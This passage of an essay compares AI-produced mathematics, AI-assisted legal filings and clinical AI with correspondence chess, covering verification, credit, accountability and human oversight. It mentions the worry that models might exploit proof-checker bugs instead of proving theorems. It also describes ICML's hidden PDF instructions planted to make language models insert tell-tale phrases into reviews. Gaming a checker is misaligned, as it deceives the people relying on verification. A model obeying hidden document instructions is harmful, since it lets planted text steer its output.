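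Mathematicians also have no opponent who checks every step. A correspondence player's opponent has days to refute each move, probably owns a strong engine, and gains a full point by succeeding. Papers have too few readers, and those readers get little reward for finding a mistake. If two referees each spent 40 hours on every one of the 722 manuscripts, the reviews would take nearly 58,000 hours, or about 29 years of full-time work for one person.

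Mistakes also spread further in mathematics than in chess. A blunder in chess affects only one game, but mathematicians build on each other's theorems, so one wrong sign invalidated three papers. In the same release, the model's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns determining which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the model.

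### What a computer check leaves to people

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. A person or an AI first writes the theorem in Lean, along with any definitions that Lean's library lacks, and then writes the proof in steps small enough for a program to follow. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it.

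None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formalization helps, because a single error led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the release had no Lean code. But Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

The kernel does not check whether the formal theorem matches the one in the paper. Suppose a paper claims that every shape of a certain kind has some property, but the Lean definition accidentally describes shapes that cannot exist. The formal claim is then true simply because there are no such shapes, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. Somebody also has to check that the code does not assume the hard part as an extra axiom. Xena's author recommends testing AI-written code for such problems, and noted in November that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's release.

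Checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. The most famous result in the release is the model's proof, in a 199-page paper, that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for trickery. A mathematician can therefore oversee the most important part of the paper by reading those lines.

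People also have to be able to trust the kernel. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some users worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen any model do this without being told to, but he wrote a new checker for Lean proofs and formally verified it. When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that November, mathematicians used Breitner's program to check it.

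The closest chess equivalent to a Lean proof is a tablebase result, which the ICCF accepts without explanation. A Lean proof deserves similar trust once somebody has checked that its formal statement matches the intended theorem. Neither shows that the person submitting it understands why the result is true.

### Credit for earlier work

A proof checker such as Lean cannot detect a missing citation. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million prize. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a committee of five outside experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) accepted the proof but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human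 work it relies on.

Correspondence players have no such duty. When Edwards beat Cruzado Dueñas with an improvement on a 2014 opening manual, he did not have to credit the manual's author. A player can even copy a grandmaster's winning idea from a published game and still receive the full point, because chess results only record who won. Mathematicians use citations to record where ideas came from, and those citations help their colleagues get jobs and grants.

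Roman Sauer's case shows how much of an AI proof can come from earlier work. His favourite technique, borrowed from ergodic theory, replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in another paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Sauer writes that the technique and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

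Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and was not complaining. He had not seen that his technique would work on either problem, so the model added something important. But someone who counted only solved problems would give Sauer, Braun and Alpert no credit.

AGMAI asks companies to search the literature for related ideas and to cite whoever introduced them, even if the model found them independently. Mathematicians expect this of each other, and it makes even more sense for a language model, which has read so much published mathematics that nobody can easily tell whether it rediscovered an idea or remembered it. The search should also be fairly easy for a company whose model can prove theorems, although AGMAI accepts that current models may not reach human standards of attribution.

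Fournier-Facio, a mathematician who criticised OpenAI in August, told Scientific American that the company should meet the same academic standards as everyone else because it is now "fully participating in high-level research". OpenAI replied that it already met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the disputed paper.

Poor attribution may also discourage people from sharing ideas. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that researchers may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions with the wider community. If someone describes a half-finished approach in a talk, an AI company could complete it by the end of the week.

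Correspondence players have always kept their preparation secret for a similar reason. This secrecy is tolerable in chess because a player reveals a new idea by using it, and everyone can then study the game. But if a mathematician hides a promising approach and never finishes the proof, others may never learn of the idea.

### The paper signed by Claude

On 2 December Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted a five-page paper signed by Claude. It gives a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

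Many journals would not have allowed the signature. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals follow, requires each author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for it. Claude arguably met the first two requirements. The ICMJE tells journals not to list chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, agrees and adds that an AI tool cannot declare conflicts of interest or sign a copyright agreement because it is not a legal entity.

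These rules bind authors only when they submit to a journal that follows them, and Anthropic itself posted the paper. The accountability argument still applies, because if the counterexample had been wrong, Claude could not have lost a job or a grant, and Anthropic would have had to answer for the mistake, as OpenAI did for the sign error.

However, the signature identifies who found the argument more accurately than a researcher's name would have. If one of the people who checked the proof had signed it alone, a hiring committee might have credited that person with solving a famous problem.

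Read strictly, the ICMJE's rules also leave a correct and important proof with no eligible author if somebody types one prompt and a model does the rest. The model cannot be an author because it is not accountable, and it is doubtful that the person has made a substantial contribution. A person who spends weeks checking and rewriting the proof might qualify, but for that work and not for the discovery.

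The ICCF uses a simpler system. The player named on the game is responsible for the result, however many of the moves came from an engine. This makes responsibility clear, but it also makes an ICCF title poor evidence of what its holder contributed.

Mathematicians could instead record credit and responsibility separately. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which sets out the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met that October, suggests borrowing a practice from the laboratory sciences, where a paper can list who did the investigation, analysis, checking and writing. The invariant subspace paper could then state that Claude found the counterexample and name the researchers who confirmed it and take responsibility for it. If a paper does not separate the roles, Harvard CMSA expects the paper's authors to understand it in detail and share responsibility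 for it, even if a computer has checked the proof.

### Rewarding understanding

Mathematicians have mostly given credit to whoever proved a theorem first. The Harvard summit recommends moving away from this, especially where someone could get the argument from an AI tool with little work. Under its recommendations, departments would give more credit for asking new questions, maintaining shared libraries of formal proofs and turning AI proofs into mathematics that people can read. They would also value independent proofs and partial progress even if an AI has since produced the same thing.

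Understanding has a practical use in mathematics that it lacks in a finished chess game. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if the right mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's solutions, they would find many new uses for them, some practical. He adds that this argument will not persuade people who are happy to let AI models do the understanding as well.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, designed its 2027 rules around whether authors understand their work. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

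Publishing the names puts authors' reputations at risk if they submit something they have not read. It also lets reviewers see who is famous, which may hurt unknown authors. The video is a weaker test than it looks, because an author can read out an AI-written explanation. ICCF adjudicators have the same problem with written analysis. Live questions would be harder to fake, but asking them about every paper would take a lot of reviewers' time.

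The early figures are not encouraging. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November. The limit of five stops one person from submitting fifty papers, but it doesn't stop a thousand people from each submitting one more than they used to. Submissions might have risen even further without the new rules, so the figures do not show that the rules failed.

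A group of theory faculty has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them (Fortnow, 2026, *How Will We Judge?*). A committee can read three papers carefully and spend an hour asking about them, which it could not do with thirty. Candidates would also have less reason to produce large numbers of papers.

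The proposal favours people who built a publication record before July 2026 over new doctoral students, who have no earlier papers to count. The experts in The Straits Times' report already expected the upheaval to hit graduate students especially hard.

An interview about three papers also tests whether candidates understand the work, not whether they discovered it. Someone could spend a month studying a proof that an AI produced from a single prompt and then answer every question well. That may not matter much to a department that wants good teachers and colleagues, and a person who can master a difficult proof in a month is probably worth hiring. It matters more if the department wants to know who will come up with good new ideas. No department has completed a full hiring season under the proposal, so its effects are unknown.

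The ICCF requires players to choose their moves but not to understand them, so it could not copy this approach without changing what it rewards. Universities have more freedom to decide what they want from the people they hire.

### Reviewers who promised not to use AI

Neither STOC nor the Harvard summit proposes banning AI from research. In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) argue that blanket bans would not stop its use for long and might only lead researchers to hide it. Nickel and Wharam said much the same about engines. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom would hold papers to the same standards of correctness whatever tools were used, and they insist that researchers not delegate everything to AI.

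A ban may be more practical for a single task, such as reviewing. STOC lets its reviewers use AI. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two sets of rules for reviewers in 2026, much as CCLA has separate events with and without engines. Some reviewers agreed not to use language models. Others could use them to understand a paper and polish their wording, but still had to judge the paper themselves.

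To catch people who broke the stricter rule, ICML's organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for language models to include two particular phrases in the review. Human readers could not see it. The organisers picked the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, which allows around 14 billion pairs, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. In March they announced that they had caught 506 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to. They rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted to the conference.

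ICML's hidden instructions provide far better evidence than CCLA has ever had, because honest players could exceed CCLA's match-rate limits by luck. Chess officials cannot use ICML's method, because a chess position cannot contain a hidden instruction.

The trap catches only careless people, however. A reviewer who asked an AI for its opinion and then wrote the review from scratch would have gone undetected, as a player who consults an engine twice a game usually does. Now that the organisers have described the trick, reviewers can look for hidden text before they upload a file.

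ICML's penalty was much harsher than CCLA's rated loss and year of probation. It also fell on co-authors who may not have known how their colleague wrote reviews. That is hard on them, but it gives everyone on a paper a reason to make sure that the reviewer among them follows the rules. A warning alone would have left ICML with an honour system like the one that had failed to satisfy American correspondence players.

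### Choosing what to study

Deciding what to analyse was one of the main things people like Hradecky and Edwards added to their engines' work. Many researchers hope to keep a similar role by choosing the questions and experiments while AI does the rest.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model or a human expert designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent carried out the experiments for both, to separate judgement about what to try from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 experts.

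The comparison was demanding for the model because it had to beat the best human attempt on each task, not the average. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts only three or four months before reaching Opus 5.5's level.

These results make it hard to argue that people will keep choosing the experiments because they have better taste. But a person and a model together might still do better than the model alone, as centaurs sometimes did in freestyle chess. A fair test would give the team and the model alone the same amount of computing, and would probably need more than eight tasks to detect a small difference.

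People also set the eight tasks. Choosing a good experiment to answer a given question is different from deciding that the question is worth asking. Researchers have to make the second decision themselves, but correspondence players never face it, because the rules of chess define their goal.

Choosing which problem to work on may earn less credit as attempts get cheaper. When a problem could take ten years of a mathematician's career, picking one that was both important and solvable was a large part of the skill. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and publish whatever worked. At a few thousand dollars per solution, a company does not need to know in advance which problems are solvable.

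Some mathematicians object to a company choosing for them. Aaronson reports that the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." He jokes that G. H. Hardy could have made the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. The joke is fair, and the objection is especially weak for the many problems that mathematicians had published hoping somebody would solve them. But Ramanujan wrote to Hardy because he wanted mathematicians to read his work. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the major results, and AGMAI wants existing non-profit institutions, not the AI companies, to decide which efforts to understand those results receive support.

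## Responsibility for AI-assisted work in courts and clinics

Judges have had more practice than mathematicians at deciding who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a language model asked for one may invent a case with a convincing name, court and date. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited several cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side could not find them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions.

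### Why the signer answers

Under Rule 11 of the American federal courts, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the document's legal claims. The Supreme Court has called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". Because the lawyer certifies the document's contents, it makes no difference whether a false citation came from a chatbot or a careless colleague.

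There are also practical reasons to hold lawyers responsible for work they do with AI. If they could blame their tools for mistakes, those with the least reliable tools would have the best excuse. A judge can also question a lawyer, fine them or stop them practising, but can't do any of this to ChatGPT. Journals refuse to list chatbots as authors for similar reasons.

A federal appeals court punished two Tennessee lawyers in March 2026 without establishing whether they had used AI. The court's opinion, *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), lists more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in their briefs. The court had ordered the lawyers to say whether they used AI and how they checked their citations, and they replied that the order was void. Each had to pay $15,000, and together they owed double costs and their opponents' legal fees for the appeal (LawNext, *Sixth Circuit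 Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*, 2026). The opinion adopts a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation the lawyer has not personally "read and verified", whatever its source.

Judges therefore avoid CCLA's problem of having to infer engine use from good moves. They only have to look up the case.

### Five citations in Alabama

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama had to divide the blame among several lawyers. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of the state's prisons. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers, from the firm Butler Snow, filed two motions that contained a total of five false citations.

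William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of law and added the cases it gave him without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, but did not normally check citations that came from a supervisor. The other supervisor, William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion. He looked mainly at the facts and headings of the second, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. Cranford then signed and filed both motions.

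Johnson's lawyers could not find the cases. One reference led to a maritime injury case, and the only real case with the same name as another cited case was a 1939 appeal about a traffic offence.

Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. Other courts had mostly imposed fines of a few thousand dollars or less. She reasoned that if such fines worked, there "would not be so many cases to cite".

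Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, because Rule 11 does not apply to motions like these, which concerned the exchange of evidence. Using that power requires bad faith or something equivalent to it. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings and broken his firm's policy. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, but Manasco held that making no effort to check met that standard. This is the most debatable part of the order, since simple recklessness does not amount to bad faith under the precedents she cites. But it's hard to see Cranford as unlucky, since a spot check of almost any of the citations would have exposed the problem.

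The signature blocks also named two lawyers who had taken no part in the motions, and Manasco released both. The ICCF is harsher here, because a player who leaves a team event still loses rating points for a substitute's bad moves.

She also released the firm. Since June 2023, it had required written permission to use tools like ChatGPT for research, as well as full checks of the results. After the scandal, it paid for 28 lawyers from another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings, and they found no more fakes. Those filings averaged about seven citations each. At five minutes per citation, a lawyer could confirm in a little over half an hour that all the citations in a filing exist and roughly support the points they are cited for.

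Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same two points of law. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and did not count it in the lawyers' favor. A correspondence player who wins by forwarding good moves without understanding them still gets full credit for the win, but a lawyer who happens to be right still has to show the court where the law comes from.

### Counting the cases

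Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases involving invented material by 23 November 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 462 cases for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI tools.

He may be right, but the decline is partly due to the delay in finding cases. The database held 1,455 cases in mid-May. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, courts had by then decided about 1,600 of the cases now in it, so Charlotin found well over a hundred of them later. The third-quarter count will probably rise in the same way, and the fall since the first quarter is only 86 cases.

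Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose. However, the database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it cannot show how many fakes went unnoticed.

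The count also measures subtler mistakes poorly. Several citations in the Tennessee briefs were to real cases that did not support the argument. Finding such an error means reading the case, which takes much longer than discovering that a case does not exist. If better tools produce fewer invented cases but more misread ones, the count could fall while checking becomes harder for lawyers.

In court, as in chess, an opponent is a useful check, because exposing the other side's false citation helps a lawyer win. But this check fails when both sides are careless. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reports that a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case after both parties filed briefs with AI-created errors.

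Some courts now want a separate promise that cited authorities exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires this verification in filings. The requirement may remind people of their duty, but Cranford had already vouched for his citations by signing. When the appeals court in the Tennessee case became suspicious, it used a better check. It asked for a copy of every cited decision from a legal database, with the quoted passages highlighted, which nobody can provide for a case that does not exist.

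### Colonoscopy after AI

The court had allowed corrected motions, so Dunn's new lawyers could rely on those. Doctors often have no such chance to correct a mistake. In a colonoscopy, a doctor draws a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. If the doctor misses one, the patient may not have another examination for years.

AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when doctors get used to this help and then work without it. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and in the three months after. Each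 of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

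If AI caused the drop, doctors may have searched less carefully because they expected the screen to alert them. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a trend over time or a different mix of patients could explain the result. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods, which is reassuring, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a harmful change.

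*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Norwegian study, found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
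| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved with AI, but their results in the first and last periods did not clearly differ after adjustment for their patients. Experienced doctors showed no detectable gain with AI or loss after it was removed.

In the Polish study, exposure to AI cut the odds of finding an adenoma by 31%. The Norwegian confidence intervals rule out a fall that large for either group, but not a smaller one that would still fit the Polish data. The studies also measured different things, and three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Neither study had a group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over time could have hidden a decline in the Norwegian study. Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival groups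 of researchers.

Whether a decline matters would depend on how often the AI is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic's detection rate is 8.1 points above its old rate when the AI is on and 6 points below it when the AI is off. Its overall rate is then higher than before if the AI is on for at least 43% of examinations. But if the 8.1 points are a gain over the new, lower rate, the AI has to be on for about 74%. Trials that compare examinations with and without AI over the same months cannot show which of these baselines is correct.

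### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of what doctors do when the AI is wrong. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

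Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given sound advice averaged about 85%, and those given the altered advice averaged about 73%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half the altered group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was presumably larger.

This is good evidence that trained doctors do not reliably catch an AI's mistakes, even when they are free to ignore it and look things up elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the bad advice misled them, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases. Part of the gap may come from doctors who rejected the bad advice and then had to manage without help. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. The trial was also small and used written cases with a time limit. A real doctor can examine the patient again, but a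 busy doctor on a ward may have less time per case than the trial allowed.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the fullest survey of human-AI teams, combines 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most people had used current kinds of AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

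When people alone outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either, but when the AI was better, the team tended to do worse than the AI alone. A sensible explanation is that the stronger partner is also better at judging when to take the other's advice. Teams also did worse on decisions, such as diagnoses, than on creative tasks, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creative work.

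These averages are weak evidence about any particular clinic, and the AI systems are now old. But if the pattern still holds, teams will do worse than the AI alone on more and more tasks as AI improves. Roughly the same thing happened in freestyle chess between 2005 and 2017.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a randomized trial with 50 doctors. Doctors who could use GPT-4 typically scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had written its prompts carefully, while the doctors had no special training, so better use of the tool might have closed some of the gap. The trial shows that access to a strong model is not enough to make people follow it when it is right.

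In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, the less experienced doctors were the ones who benefited, which fits the idea that help is most useful to people who perform worse without it. But the study did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether doctors using the AI did better than the AI would have done by itself.

A Swedish trial of breast screening divided the work between AI and radiologists. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report the results for almost 106,000 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the system sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, with 44% fewer readings. This is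 a much better result than most of the older experiments would have suggested, and it came from real patients. However, the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and did not test the AI alone.

### A reviewer who makes things worse

Doctors who accept bad advice make the same mistake as Hradecky's opponent, who followed Fritz 8 into a loss. A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Suppose that a system gives the right answer in 95 of 100 cases, and a reviewer checks them all:

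| System's answer | Reviewer's decision | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | 89 | Right |
| Right | Overturns it | 6 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Corrects it | 4 | Right |
| Wrong | Accepts it | 1 | Wrong |

The reviewer catches 80% of the system's errors, but only 93 final answers are right, fewer than the clinic would have had without the reviewer.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and h the share of right answers that the reviewer overturns. Review changes the share of right answers by

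ec − (1 − e)h.

In the example this is 0.04 − 0.06, or −0.02. The reviewer overturns just over 6% of the right answers, and would have to overturn no more than about 4% to break even. This limit falls as the system improves. If the system is right 99% of the time and the reviewer still catches 80% of errors, the reviewer breaks even by overturning about one right answer in 124. A reviewer who improved the results of last year's system could therefore make this year's worse, with no loss of skill.

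A clinic can't tell whether its reviewers improve the system's answers or make them worse if it records only the final answers, or counts only the errors that reviewers catch. It needs to keep the system's original answer, the reviewer's final answer and the correct answer, which should be established later by someone who doesn't know which answer came from the system and which from the reviewer.

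To judge whether review helps overall, the clinic needs to find the correct answers only for cases where the reviewer overturned the system's answer, because review changes nothing in the others. This avoids the expense of checking every case. The example has ten overturned answers, and a 6–4 split among them could easily be luck. If that split continued, the clinic would need about 100 overturned answers, or 1,000 cases, to be fairly confident that its reviewer was doing harm, by the usual standard of two standard errors.

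To learn how many errors the reviewer misses, the clinic must also check a random sample of accepted answers. To learn how well the reviewer would do alone, it must ask for their opinion before showing them the system's, much as Berliner analysed each position afresh before opening his old notes. In colonoscopy the records may lack the correct answer, since a polyp that nobody sees goes unrecorded, which is one reason researchers rely on detection rates.

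The clinic should also record how serious each mistake was. If the reviewer caught four missed cancers but caused six unnecessary biopsies, most patients would want the reviewer to stay, even though the number of right answers fell from 95 to 93.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a company must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

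- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Another article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

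These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include screening job applicants and helping judges to research and apply the law. For AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Drafting a motion with ChatGPT is not a listed use, but the lawyer still has the older duty to check what they file.

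Article 14 requires more than a person who clicks "approve". But the reviewer who turned 95 right answers into 93 could satisfy every item on its list by understanding the system, being wary of automation bias and feeling free to override the system. A regulator might argue that such oversight is not effective, but would need the records described above to prove it. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not explicitly require anyone to check whether the overridden answers were correct.

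### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

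One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because they relied on a control room light that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they rarely did. They made serious mistakes, but designers and airlines had created the conditions for them, including the pilots' lack of practice.

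The Polish doctors could end up in a similar position. Suppose a clinic introduces AI, its doctors gradually search less carefully, and one of them misses an adenoma on a day when the AI is off. The patient's records will name the doctor. But if the study is right about the cause, the clinic contributed to the mistake, and the doctor may not have known that their detection rate had fallen.

The main reply to Elish is that a named person has a reason to check. If nobody in particular will face consequences for an error, everybody can leave the checking to somebody else. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) gives some experimental support for this. Students carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and those whom the researchers held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of automation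 bias. The students had less to lose than a doctor or a lawyer, but also less practice, so it's unclear how well the result applies to courts and clinics.

The Alabama case shows that having lawyers sign a document may not be enough to ensure that someone checks it. Three lawyers put their names to the motions, and each assumed that another had checked the citations or would do so. Adding a fourth would probably not have helped. After the scandal, Butler Snow promised to make checking explicit by requiring that every citation be checked before filing and issuing a reminder that junior lawyers must verify even what a senior colleague sends them.

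Elish's argument does not excuse Cranford, who had the authority to check the citations and needed only minutes to do it. It would apply much better to a radiologist whose hospital expects them to approve an AI's reading of 100 scans an hour, or one every 36 seconds. The hospital would have a named person to blame for a missed cancer, and the radiologist would have good reason to look carefully but too little time.
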